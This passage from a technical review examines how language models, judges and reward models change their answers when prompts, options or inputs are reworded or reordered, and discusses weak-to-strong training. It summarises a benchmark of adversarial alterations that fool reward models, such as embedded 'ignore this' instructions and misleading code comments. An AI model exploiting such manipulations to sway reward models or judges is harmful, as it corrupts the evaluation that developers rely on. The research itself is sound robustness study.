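The researchers wrote four versions of this prompt with the same information. The first put each item on its own line, the second changed the order of the items, the third used XML-style tags, and the fourth was ordinary prose. They trained models on the first version and tested them on all four. In the household world, two Flan-T5 models with 78 and 780 million parameters succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with the training prompt, compared with at most 45 per cent before training. Success dropped by over 30 per cent with the prose version. In the grid world, the tagged version caused a similar drop. Models with up to 7 billion parameters showed the same tendency in additional tests. Training on all four versions made results more even, but success was lower than when a model was trained and tested on a single version.

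Aissi and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations. Representations of two different situations in the same format had a similarity of about 0.99, while those of the same situation in two formats had a similarity of only 0.4 to 0.55. These figures were almost the same before fine-tuning, so the dependence on format was already there, and fine-tuning did not remove it.

In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train models on one task and then on a second, with either the original instruction for the second task or one of 20 paraphrases. They tested the models on both tasks and on a third that the models had not seen. The wording barely affected performance on the second task, but it had large effects on the other two. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained to summarise product reviews as its second task, one paraphrase lowered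 its score on the first task by 65 per cent compared with the original instruction, and another raised it by 91 per cent. Performance on the unseen task moved in the same direction.

These results show that two instructions can lead to similar accuracy on the training task and still produce quite different models. Shi and colleagues tested each model on the second task with the instruction it had trained on, so the results are not evidence that the models failed on new wordings of that task.

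### Can both findings be true?

Choi compared unfamiliar wordings of an instruction with one another, before and after fine-tuning, and found that training often evens out performance across them. Aissi and colleagues compared unfamiliar wordings with the familiar one, after training only, and found that performance drops when the wording is new. Both can be true of the same model. For example, a model might score 50 and 60 per cent with two wordings before training, then 78 and 80 per cent with the same two after training with a third, with which it scores 90 per cent. The gap between the two unfamiliar wordings has shrunk from 10 points to 2, so the model has become less sensitive to unfamiliar wordings. It has also overfitted to its training prompt, because it scores at least 10 points lower with the other two.

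The ESCI results contain a mild case of this, because the ten test instructions included the two used for training. With free generation, training on the first instruction raised accuracy with that instruction by 5.5 points, from 64.8 to 70.3 per cent, but raised the average over the other nine by only 1.1 points. Training on the tenth raised accuracy with that instruction by 3.1 points and the average over the other nine by 1.2. Leaving out the training instruction also changes the apparent effect on sensitivity. The standard deviation of seed-averaged accuracy over the other nine instructions fell from about 1.2 to 0.8 points for the model trained on the first instruction, but still rose, from about 1.2 to 1.5, for the model trained on the tenth.

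The size of the drop may depend on the task. A search-relevance model makes one decision per passage, but an agent makes a series of decisions, and its errors can accumulate. If an episode took 20 steps and any wrong step ruined it, an agent that made new errors on 2 per cent of steps after the instruction changed would lose about a third of its successes. Real agents can sometimes recover from errors, so this overstates the effect, but a large fall in success can still come from a low flip rate at each step.

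Model size explains part of Choi's pattern, because the smallest Qwen3 model was the most sensitive before fine-tuning and the largest was only slightly sensitive. Size can't explain why the agents overfitted, since most of them were smaller than any Qwen3 model. The training method is a more likely reason. The agents trained for 500,000 steps on rewards from a narrow environment, while the relevance models made three passes over 10,000 labelled examples. The agents also faced bigger changes, including reordered information and new tags. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

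### A student with one fixed template

A student that is always prompted with its training template won't encounter any of these changes in wording or layout. The results on training prompts are mildly reassuring in this case, because paraphrasing the template before training has little effect on task accuracy, and the student is then used with the wording it handles best. Its answers could still flip when the text inside the template changes.

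Instruction sensitivity may not be a good guide to those flips, because a model whose answers don't depend on the wording of its instruction may still change them when its input is reworded. Fierro and colleagues measured both kinds of sensitivity in the same family of models. Besides the MMLU test, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and its ten instruction-tuned versions on four classification tasks (two versions of natural language inference, recognising paraphrases, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) and compared each model's labels for original and paraphrased inputs.

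Averaged over the four tasks, the original model changed its label on 15.3 per cent of the paraphrased inputs, and the instruction-tuned versions did so on 10.6 to 15.2 per cent. The version trained on instruction data from GPT-4 had the 15.2 per cent rate, almost the same as the original's, even though its MMLU spread was only 0.3 points, against 1.6 for the original. In that case, sensitivity to the instruction was a poor guide to how often paraphrasing the input changed the label.

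These are flip rates for fine-tuned models with a fixed task, which the averages from Choi and Sclar and colleagues cannot provide. The rates from Fierro and colleagues are well above the 2.6 per cent that would guarantee correction in the film-review example at η = 0.1, but below the 33 per cent that would rule the guarantee out. They are also much higher than the estimate of about 3 per cent for the MNLI classifiers. Part of the difference may come from faulty paraphrases, the difficulty of the tasks (the LLaMA models averaged only 74 to 78 per cent accuracy), and the inclusion of items that a model first got wrong, which Arakelyan and colleagues excluded. All of these models learned from the datasets' own labels, so the rates do not show how learning from a weaker model's mistakes would affect a student's consistency.

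## Do preference and multiple-choice models keep their answer when options are reordered or reworded?

In some weak-to-strong experiments, the student chooses between alternatives. In reward modelling, a model learns which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and developers then use its scores to train the chatbot. Burns and colleagues included this task, and their students usually recovered only about a tenth of the accuracy gap between the teacher and a large model trained on correct labels. They also used several multiple-choice datasets. In both kinds of task, a tester can change the order of the alternatives as well as their wording.

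### Reordering multiple-choice options

In an early study, *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on questions with three to five options and found very large order effects. They used the correct answers to look for the option order that helped the model most on each question and the one that hurt it most.

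| Model and task | Accuracy in the original order | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, logical deduction | 92.3% | 84.2% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 84.3% | 71.7% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4, abstract algebra | 57.0% | 27.0% | 80.0% |
| InstructGPT, logical deduction | 64.0% | 24.6% | 98.7% |
| InstructGPT, abstract algebra | 33.0% | 2.0% | 72.0% |

The highest figure is the share of questions the model got right in at least one order, and the lowest is the share it got right in every order. The gap between them is therefore an any-of-k flip rate that counts only changes between right and wrong answers. GPT-4's gap of 13.1 points on logical deduction means that it got about 13 per cent of those questions right in some orders and wrong in others. A single random shuffle would change far fewer answers.

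In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) ran a larger test with 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once per rotation of its options, so that every option appeared once beside each letter. A question flips if the text of the model's chosen option changes in any rotation. For example, Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations of a question about the type of energy a radiator gives off, so it chose heat, electrical, solar and light in turn.

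This is again an any-of-k rate, which counts a question as flipped if any two rotations give different answers. When a four-option question flips, at least half of the pairs of rotations disagree, so the average flip rate for two random rotations is between half the published rate and the full rate. On benchmarks with three or more options, accuracy was on average 16.7 percentage points higher when the correct answer was at the best letter than when it was at the worst. Only questions that flip can contribute to that difference, so on average at least 16.7 per cent of questions flipped.

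Flip rates fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a question with K options that flips produces at least one wrong answer in K rotations. A model with accuracy A therefore has a flip rate of at most K(1 − A), which is 20 per cent for four options and 95 per cent accuracy. But the correlation also held where this limit had no effect. As with the fine-tuned classifiers, flips were concentrated on close decisions. In about 85 per cent of comparisons between a flipping question and a stable one, the model's top two options were closer in probability for the flipping question.

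Strong models can be quite stable on questions they find easy. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options in law-school admission questions changed the outcome on 0.5 to 6.2 per cent of items for large commercial models such as GPT-5, and on 25 to 30 per cent for small models. The small models went from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, which the paper interprets as random variation rather than a response to position. This is weak evidence, because if each letter is correct equally often, a model that answers A whenever it is unsure will also gain about as many questions from a shuffle as it loses. The paper's tests of how often models chose each letter are more informative, and they found no significant preference for any letter.

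Position bias may also be hard to detect in very accurate models. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test of four commercial models in which the bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 per cent. Above that range, the models made too few mistakes for it to show.

### Preference for a position or for a letter

In an ordinary list, the option labelled A always comes first, so moving the texts can't show whether the letter or the position influences the model. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, separated the two with two tests. In one, they reversed the letters but left the texts in place. In the other, they reversed the order of the lettered options, so each text kept its letter but changed position.

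On WinoGrande, a set of two-option questions about what a missing word refers to, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model was in effect choosing a position and the 13-billion-parameter model a letter. The smaller model changed its answer on 4 per cent of questions when the letters moved and on 97 per cent when the positions did. For the larger model, the figures were 89 and 4 per cent. Both models were right less than half the time. An ordinary swap of the two texts changed nearly every answer from both models, so it could not have shown which model was choosing by position and which by letter.

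PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to the position of the answer options than to their letters in 17 of 18 comparisons. On science questions, Gemini Pro changed 16 per cent of its answers when positions changed and 6 per cent when letters did. However, *Bits or permutations?* cites other work that identifies the letters as a main cause of bias, so which has more effect probably depends on the model and the task.

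Anyone trying to prevent flips needs to know what causes them. Ok and colleagues prove that if every option appears equally often beside every letter, then

unevenness of all letter choices = flip rate × unevenness of letter choices on flipping questions,

where unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of the answers. A model can therefore lean less towards one letter while flipping just as often. This is what happened when they divided each letter's probability by an estimate of the model's general preference for that letter. The choices became more even, but the flip rate barely moved.

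Combining each order with its reverse worked better. This method multiplies each option's probabilities under the two orders and chooses the option with the largest product. It reduced the number of questions whose answer changed with option order by about a third and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation by 6.2 points, so some of the added consistency was in wrong answers.

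### Judges that read two texts together

Order effects also occur when a judge model decides which of two texts is better. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with four judges and summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. Each judge saw all 1,200 pairs of summaries twice, once in each order, and had to pick a winner each time. The table gives the share of pairs for which the swap changed the winner, for prompts with the article before or after the summaries.

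| Judge | Article first | Summaries first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 32.7% |

With the article placed before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict on 53 per cent of pairs when the summaries were swapped. It chose whichever summary came first both times on 52 per cent of pairs, and whichever came second both times on only 1 per cent. A judge that chose at random would also flip on about half the pairs, but it would favour the two positions equally, so random choice doesn't explain these flips. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, so a preference for "first" or "last" partly depended on the prompt's layout.

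The summaries in these pairs were hard to rank because they were very similar in content and nearly equal in length. Zarei and colleagues had matched the lengths because judges otherwise favoured the longer summary. Flip rates would probably be lower for pairs with an obvious winner. Two of the judges could also give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so the swap may not have caused every flip. Allowing the answer "equal" did not reliably make verdicts more consistent on its own. In six of the eight combinations, it increased the share of pairs on which the two verdicts differed, counting changes between "equal" and a winner.

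All four judges were prompted, with no fine-tuning for this task. For fine-tuned judges, researchers often report consistent accuracy, which normally counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better reply in both orders. This measure combines flips with stable mistakes, but ordinary accuracy can separate them. A pair that flips is right in exactly one of its two orders, so

flip rate = 2 × (accuracy averaged over both orders − consistent accuracy).

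A judge with 80 per cent accuracy and 70 per cent consistent accuracy changes its answer on 20 per cent of pairs. If only the consistent accuracy is known, that share could be anything up to 30 per cent.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the consistent accuracy of judges with 8 and 24 billion parameters. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. Judges trained on answers from older, weaker models scored lower on mathematics answers from newer, stronger models. The judges could have changed their choice more often when the answers were reordered, chosen the wrong answer in both orders more often, or both, so the lower scores are weak evidence that order effects grew.

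*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) measures how often fine-tuned models flip, or change their answer when the listed options are swapped. It uses BBQ, a set of questions about social groups that often give too little information to identify the right person. One model, Laya, gave option A a probability of 0.83 when A stood for poor people and 0.84 when it stood for rich people. Laya flipped on 22 to 33 per cent of items, depending on the social category, and the fine-tuned language models were in a similar range. A 9-billion-parameter base model flipped on 40 to 67 per cent with its reasoning mode on, but on only 18 to 27 per cent with it off. Comparing the fine-tuned models with the base model only in reasoning mode would wrongly credit fine-tuning with a difference that the reasoning setting can produce.

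Some models change their answers much less often. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) cites a model trained on shuffled options that changed 2.3 to 2.8 per cent of its answers when the options were reordered. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, another model changed its answer on 1 per cent of items, but mainly because it almost always declined to choose.

### Scoring each reply separately

A reward model can avoid order effects entirely if it never reads the two replies together. Burns and colleagues used this design. Their model reads the conversation d with one reply and gives it a score s, then does the same for the other reply in a separate pass. The predicted probability that people prefer the second reply, c₂, to the first, c₁, is

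σ( s(d, c₂) − s(d, c₁) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Swapping the replies reverses the sign of the difference between their scores, and σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so the same reply still wins. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.6, the reply that scores 2.0 wins in either position. This holds for any model weights, including those of a student that has copied its teacher's mistakes. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a more recent study of weak-to-strong reward models, also scores each prompt-reply pair separately.

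Burns and colleagues removed option order from their multiple-choice tasks too. They split each question into separate inputs, each containing the question and one candidate answer, and trained the model to label that answer right or wrong. They kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each question. No input listed the options together, so the student had no position or letter to prefer. The high flip rates of prompted judges and multiple-choice models are therefore not evidence about these students.

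A few of their other tasks could still have order effects. In PAWS, for instance, the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. A classifier that reads both sentences together may change its answer when their order is swapped, even though the correct answer stays the same.

Perfect consistency under swaps doesn't help correct the teacher's errors in this reward-modelling experiment, because the teacher also scored each reply separately. If the teacher prefers the worse reply, it does so in both orders. Swapping the replies therefore never links a wrong pseudolabel to a right one, and the theorem requires such links.

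For student models like those of Burns and colleagues, the relevant variants are rewordings of the conversation or the replies. Scoring each reply separately does not prevent these from changing which reply the model picks. Suppose paraphrasing the first reply lowers its score from 2.0 to 1.7, and paraphrasing the second raises its score from 1.6 to 1.8. Both changes are small, but the second reply now has the higher score.

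### Rewording for reward models

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models in *reWordBench*, using altered versions of RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse reply. Seven of the models score each reply separately, and three read both together. The 28 alterations include fixed changes such as added quotation marks, simulated real-world noise such as paraphrases and typos, and changes specific to subjects such as programming. The table shows ranking accuracy before and after some of these alterations for two models that score replies separately and one that reads both together. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

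| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B (separate) | Skywork-Reward 27B (separate) | Skywork-Critic 70B (together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the prompt and both replies | 91 → 75% | 83 → 68% | 92 → 82% |
| Keyboard typos | 91 → 87% | 83 → 66% | 92 → 90% |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90 → 59% | 83 → 63% | 92 → 59% |
| Better reply quoted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91 → 82% | 79 → 64% | 95 → 81% |
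| Answer formats of the two replies exchanged (mathematics) | 95 → 73% | 91 → 71% | 97 → 83% |
| Comment "bad" on each line of the better code, "good" on the worse | 93 → 22% | 80 → 39% | 99 → 42% |
| Each program followed by the other, which never runs | 93 → 15% | 80 → 49% | 99 → 49% |

Adding ten quotation marks to each side of the text changed accuracy by at most 4 points in any of the ten models. The misleading code comments, by contrast, pushed several models far below chance. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters fell from 96 to 10 per cent accuracy, so the comments must have reversed its preference on at least 86 per cent of the pairs. Few real programmers label good code "bad" line by line, though, so such variants would have little weight in a neighbourhood.

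Paraphrases and typos are closer to what users write. For these, too, the drop in accuracy is only the minimum share of preferences that flipped. Skywork-Reward 8B's accuracy fell from 91 to 75 per cent under paraphrase, so its preference flipped on between 16 and 34 per cent of pairs. Preferences can also flip when accuracy rises. Adding a random Twitter handle raised another model's accuracy from 71 to 80 per cent, so its preference flipped on at least 9 per cent of pairs.

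The models in the table were among the best on the original benchmark, and Wu and colleagues suspect that some had overfitted to it. The format result supports this suspicion. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, the better reply always puts its final answer in a box and the worse reply puts it under a heading, so a model could learn to reward the box. It would then lose accuracy when the formats are swapped.

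Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated replies in open-ended conversations. Under paraphrase, its accuracy fell by 5.0 points on ordinary chat, 6.6 on harder chat, 4.9 on reasoning and 11.8 on safety. Training it to give paraphrases similar scores reduced the loss on ordinary chat to 1.4 points. The training data had no dedicated safety examples, which may explain the larger drop on safety. Ordinary chat is the closest match to the training data, and the 5.0-point loss there implies a flip rate of at least 5 per cent. This is above the film-review limit of 2.6 per cent, though that limit comes from a different task and teacher.

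Some of these flips may be legitimate. A paraphrased film review keeps its label if the sentiment survives, but people may prefer one chatbot reply to another because it is clearer or better written. If a language model rewrites both replies, it may improve the worse one more and remove the reason for the preference. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of altered texts by hand.

### Robot reward models

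Robot tasks avoid part of this problem because the behaviour stays fixed when the goal is reworded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models a record of a robot's actions and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, its progress towards a goal. They then reworded the goal, for example from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". They counted a flip when the rating moved between failure (1 or 2) and success (4 or 5).

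The test covered 14 general-purpose models and two dedicated reward models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each record had about nine rewordings. In each cell below, the first figure is the average flip rate, and the second is the share of records rated a failure under some wordings and a success under others.

| Rewording | Dedicated 4B | Dedicated 8B | Range of general models |
|---|---|---|---|
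| Synonyms | 0.9%, 3.4% | 0.9%, 3.4% | 1.3–19.6%, 5.1–59.3% |
| Sentence structure | 2.0%, 7.2% | 2.5%, 10.2% | 5.1–21.7%, 14.4–56.3% |
| Describing the action instead of the result, or the reverse | 4.5%, 8.6% | 4.2%, 11.4% | 4.7–26.4%, 16.4–60.7% |

These rewordings count in the theorem's sense if users describe goals in their own words. For synonyms, the dedicated models' flip rate is below the film-review limit of 2.6 per cent, and the flips were concentrated on a few records. Only 3.4 per cent of records received contradictory ratings, whereas about 8 per cent would have if the flips had fallen at random. One flip in nine exceeds a tolerance of 0.1, so 3.4 per cent is a rough estimate of the non-robust share p at that tolerance. Moves to or from the middle rating of 3 do not count as flips, so the ratings were less stable than these figures suggest.

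Faulty rewordings could explain some of the lowest rates but not the higher ones. Three language models screened the rewordings, and people who checked a sample of 169 that had passed objected to only one, about 0.6 per cent.

Jeung and colleagues attribute the dedicated models' stability to training on robot behaviour with progress ratings. Larger size did not reliably help the general models. The dedicated models were also much more accurate, with an average error of 0.3 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale, compared with roughly 0.7 to 1.4 for the others. Accurate models have fewer borderline cases to flip. The dedicated models also had an advantage because the same research group built them and the collection of robot records used for the benchmark. Their training ratings did not come from a weaker model, so a student trained on faulty pseudolabels may be less stable.

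## Does training on weak labels make the student follow irrelevant cues?

Nearly all the flip rates so far come from models trained on correct labels. Some of the labels a weak-to-strong student trains on are wrong, which can make its answers less consistent. For example, it might copy the teacher's mistake on a review but label a paraphrase of that review correctly, which counts as a flip.

### How copied mistakes cause flips

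Take a student that copies its teacher exactly, and an input x that the teacher mislabels. Suppose there are two labels and every neighbour of x has the same true label as x. The student then gives x the wrong label, along with every neighbour that the teacher also mislabels, and gives the other neighbours the right label. So

r(f, x) = the share of x's neighbours that the teacher labels correctly.

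At an input that the teacher labels correctly, r(f, x) is the share of neighbours that the teacher mislabels. In the hundred-review example, if all five reviews in a group are neighbours of one another, r(f, x) is 1 at each mislabelled review and 0.25 at each of the others. The copying student's average flip rate is therefore 40 per cent, although its teacher mislabels only 20 per cent of the reviews.

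The correction theorem requires a teacher that often changes its label between linked inputs and a student that rarely does. The data expand well only if many links join an input the teacher labels correctly to one of the same class that it labels incorrectly, and the teacher's label changes across each of those links. But training rewards the student for matching the teacher everywhere, and a student that matched it exactly would change its label wherever the teacher does.

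Real students copy only some of their teachers' mistakes. The same reasoning still applies to every mistake that a student makes, copied or not. At an input that the student gets wrong, r(f, x) is the share of neighbours that it gets right. If the student's true error is ε, and it labels an average share g of the neighbours of its mistakes correctly, then

average flip rate ≥ ε · g.

Correctly labelled inputs next to a mistake also flip. If all neighbourhoods have equal weight, these inputs add as much to the average flip rate as the mistakes do, making it 2εg.

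A student trained on pseudolabels usually makes more mistakes than the same model trained on correct labels. Suppose their error rates are 20 and 10 per cent, and each version correctly labels a quarter of the neighbours of its mistakes. With equal weights, their flip rates are 10 and 5 per cent. Measuring only the version trained on correct labels would underestimate the student's flip rate by half.

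Mistakes that fill a whole neighbourhood are the exception, because a student can copy them without changing its answer between neighbouring inputs. The mistakes on the sarcastic reviews described earlier are an example.

The film-review experiment gives a rough idea of how much copying takes place. Adding the teacher's error to the student's counts each shared mistake twice and each disagreement once, so

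copied mistakes = (teacher's error + student's error − disagreement) / 2.

Judging by the published figures, the SentenceBERT student copied the teacher's mistake on about 1.5 per cent of the labelled negative reviews, or a seventh of those the teacher got wrong. It did so on about 20 per cent of the positive ones, or three fifths of the teacher's mistakes. These estimates are rough because the worst-case figures may come from different training runs.

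Even in the successful half of that experiment, the student could exceed the flip-rate limits. It was wrong on 4 per cent of the labelled negative reviews. Those mistakes alone would push its average flip rate above the 2.6 per cent limit if it correctly labelled more than 65 per cent of the neighbours of the reviews it got wrong. It would exceed the stricter limit of 0.6 per cent if it correctly labelled more than 15 per cent of them.

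### The bag-of-words student

Lang and colleagues also trained a bag-of-words classifier, a student whose only input is word counts. The table compares its accuracy with that of the SentenceBERT student.

| | Bag-of-words | SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|
| All test reviews, after training on correct labels | 84.9% | 89.4% |
| All test reviews, after training on the teacher's labels | 50.1% | 81.8% |
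| Negative reviews that the teacher labelled | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Positive reviews that the teacher labelled | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Negative reviews that the teacher left unlabelled | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| Positive reviews that the teacher left unlabelled | 0.0% | 74.9% |

The last four rows are for students trained on the teacher's labels. On the reviews that the teacher labelled, the bag-of-words student exactly matched the teacher's accuracies of 89.5 and 67.1 per cent and corrected none of the teacher's errors. It classified every review that contained neither keyword as negative.

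Lang and colleagues did not measure how often this student's answers flip, but the keyword rule determines when they do. The student labels the review about "an incredible burden" positive, but negative if "horrible" replaces "incredible". Deleting "incredible" also flips the label, because the student answers "negative" when neither word appears. For a mislabelled negative review, r(f, x) is the share of paraphrases in which "incredible" no longer outnumbers "horrible". That share is probably large, since "incredible" has many synonyms.

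The student's correct answers on positive reviews all depend on the word "incredible", so each one flips whenever a paraphrase drops that word. If paraphrases often drop it, the student could be non-robust on up to 67 per cent of the positive reviews that the teacher labelled.

An average over the whole dataset would hide this. The student labels fewer than 2 per cent of all reviews positive, so most reviews and their paraphrases both get the label "negative". Its overall flip rate would be low even though its accuracy is no better than chance.

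The first row of the table shows that the labels caused the problem, since the same kind of classifier reached 84.9 per cent when trained on correct ones. It must have used many words to do so, because the two keywords occur in only a small share of the reviews. Changing one word would presumably flip its predictions much less often. For this type of model, a flip rate measured after training on correct labels would therefore be a poor guide to the flip rate after training on pseudolabels. Switching from correct labels to pseudolabels lowered the SentenceBERT student's accuracy by only 7.6 points, against 34.8 for the bag-of-words student, so a pretrained representation seems to give a good deal of protection.

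### Why the teacher's own cues do the most harm

Fine-tuning rewards a student for using any feature that predicts the training labels. The accuracies above and the class sizes imply that about three quarters of the reviews the teacher labels positive are truly positive, and about 85 per cent of those it labels negative are truly negative. The two keywords therefore help a student trained on correct labels, but they sometimes predict the wrong label. When the teacher supplies the labels, the keywords predict them correctly every time, and nothing else in the review predicts them as accurately.

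A cue does less damage if it is unrelated to the teacher's mistakes, even if it causes just as many flips. In the dense version of the hundred-review example, the copying student corrects nothing because its flips fall on exactly the links that join good reviews to bad ones. Suppose another student has the same average flip rate, about 4.5 per cent, but its flips are caused by punctuation unrelated to the teacher's mistakes. It still gives both reviews the same label in about 95 per cent of the links between good and bad reviews, so it can correct most of the bad ones.

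Burns and colleagues tested how the pattern of a teacher's mistakes affects what students learn. They started with correct labels and made several faulty sets, each as accurate as a real small model's labels. They put the mistakes on random examples, the longest texts, the shortest texts, or examples that were easy or hard for a large model. On the three datasets they show, results varied widely with the pattern of mistakes. With random mistakes, students often kept improving throughout training. When the mistakes were on the longest texts, students learned them much faster than they learned a real small model's mistakes.

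The neighbourhood theory can account for this contrast. A random mistake is usually surrounded by correctly labelled paraphrases, so a consistent student can't reproduce it. But paraphrases of a very long text are mostly very long too, so a student can learn to mislabel such texts without often changing its answer between paraphrases. The experiment included no paraphrases, so it does not test this explanation directly.

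A second experiment used linear classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The teacher had access to only some of the features and the student had access to all of them, so the student could copy the teacher perfectly. The student improved on the teacher only slightly. When Burns and colleagues replaced the teacher's labels with equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

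They also made copying as easy as possible by adding the teacher's label to every prompt, as "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", and then asking what the model thought. On the original tasks, students had recovered about 20 per cent of the accuracy gap between the teacher and a large model trained on correct labels. With the added sentence, they recovered 0.2 per cent. This is an extreme case because the cue was so obvious, but it shows that capable language models will follow an irrelevant sentence if that is the easiest way to predict the training labels.

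A cue like the added sentence would also produce flips. If a paraphrase changes the teacher's label, it changes the added sentence too, so a student that relies on that sentence flips its answer whenever the teacher's label flips.

### Overfitting and agreement in larger students

Ordinary weak-to-strong training gives the student no such hint. In Burns and colleagues' main experiments, overfitting mainly affected students much larger than their teachers. These students often improved at first and then became less accurate, while students closer in size to their teachers usually improved throughout training.

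Stopping training at the best moment, as judged by correct labels, would have raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points on the language tasks. Stopping when agreement with the pseudolabels was best gained only about a third of that. For reward modelling, stopping at the ideal moment would have added about 5 points. So the number of copied mistakes depends on when training ends, and the flip rate probably does too.

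Larger students tended to agree less with their teachers, especially on examples that the teacher had got wrong. By the argument above, fewer copied mistakes should mean fewer flips, unless the student replaces them with mistakes of its own. Burns and colleagues warn that the trend toward less agreement may not last, because their students had no particular experience of imitating small models, whereas future models trained on large amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes.

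In reward modelling, students usually recovered only a tenth of the gap and almost never more than a fifth, even when teacher and student were close in size. The published charts show accuracies between about 60 and 72 per cent, so the teachers were wrong on at least 28 per cent of comparisons. With teachers that weak, the theorem can guarantee correction only if the non-robust share is below 22 per cent, even for a student that makes no mistakes.

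Copying is one possible reason for the poor results, but Burns and colleagues also suggest that pretrained models may not represent human preferences clearly. To test this, they trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without ratings, and then fine-tuned it on the teacher's labels. This raised the share of the gap recovered by 10 to 20 points, which supports their explanation.

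A student can also copy its teacher's mistakes without losing the knowledge needed to avoid them. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the student model's final activations for a selection of language tasks. The classifier was 72 per cent accurate on the original model and 78 per cent accurate after they had fine-tuned the model on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 per cent. Weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, even though they also taught the model some wrong outputs.

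### Robustness to altered text

In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested language models trained on weak labels on altered inputs. Their main teacher was a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, and their main student had 410 million. One test used short film reviews rewritten in other styles, for example with Shakespearean words. The other used AdvGLUE++, a collection of texts that automated attacks had altered to mislead language models. It covers tasks such as sentiment analysis and natural language inference.

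With ordinary fine-tuning, the student was more accurate than its teacher on both kinds of altered text, but less accurate than the same large model trained on correct labels. This order would appear if weak labels made the student less stable, but also if they only made it less accurate. A student that gives the same wrong answer for a review and all its rewritten versions scores badly even though its answer never changes.

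Pawelczyk and colleagues also made the teacher more robust but trained the student as usual. When they added random noise to the teacher's word representations during training, the teacher scored 72 per cent on restyled reviews and the student 75 per cent. When they trained the teacher on attacked texts, its accuracy on such texts rose from 71 to 78 per cent. The student also improved but no longer did better than its teacher. Some of a teacher's robustness can therefore pass to the student through the labels alone.

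A more robust teacher has a drawback for the correction theorem. If the teacher flips less often but makes about as many mistakes, fewer links join good inputs to bad ones, so expansion falls. The problem is smaller when the teacher becomes more robust by making fewer mistakes.

These tests are close to what the consistency condition requires, but they measure accuracy on altered text. They do not compare the student's label for each input with those for its paraphrases, so they give no flip rate. Many of the alterations would also be rare in real data.

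### Misleading backgrounds

A spurious correlation is a link between the correct label and a cue that is irrelevant to the task, and it holds in most of the data. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. A classifier that relies on the background can do well on typical photographs but fail on the minority where the bird and background do not match.

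Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when such a minority is rare in the data used to train the teacher, the student or both. Their theory covers linear regression. Let a be the minority's share of the teacher's training data, b its share of the student's data and t its share of the test data. If the two models represent the cue in completely different ways and pseudolabels are plentiful, their errors are proportional to

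teacher: d + (t − a)²M
student: 1 + (b − a)²M.

Here d is at least 2 and grows with the number of features that carry the cue into the teacher's representation. M measures how far apart the majority and minority groups are in that representation, relative to the spread within each.

The student always does better than the teacher if their data have the same minority share (b = a), but it may not if the shares differ. For example, with a = 0.4, b = 0.1 and t = 0.5, the student does worse than the teacher once M exceeds 12.5(d − 1), however many pseudolabels it gets.

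The theory also covers models that represent the cue in similar ways. When a and b are equal, the student's advantage shrinks as the two representations become more alike, so a cue that both models share does more harm here too. However, the teacher in this theory makes mistakes because it has seen too few examples, so more data would remove them, whereas the keyword teacher would keep making its mistakes however many reviews it saw.

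Liu and colleagues then tested pretrained image models on Waterbirds and three similar datasets, with ten teacher–student pairs on each. They trained only the final classification layer of each model. The test data was balanced, so the cue did not help predict the label.

When the teacher had learned from balanced data, adding minority images to the student's data increased the student's lead over the teacher in 36 of the 40 cases. When the teacher had learned from data with few or no minority images, balancing the student's data reduced the student's lead in 32 of the 40 cases. The second result is surprising because balanced data normally discourages a model from relying on the background.

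The pseudolabels probably explain this. Suppose the teacher labels every photograph by its background. If 5 per cent of the student's photographs have mismatched backgrounds, a student that classifies by the type of bird still matches 95 per cent of the pseudolabels. If half are mismatched, it matches only 50 per cent, while a student that classifies by background matches them all. Balancing the data therefore pushes the student towards using the background. Real teachers rely on the background only partly, so the actual effect should be weaker.

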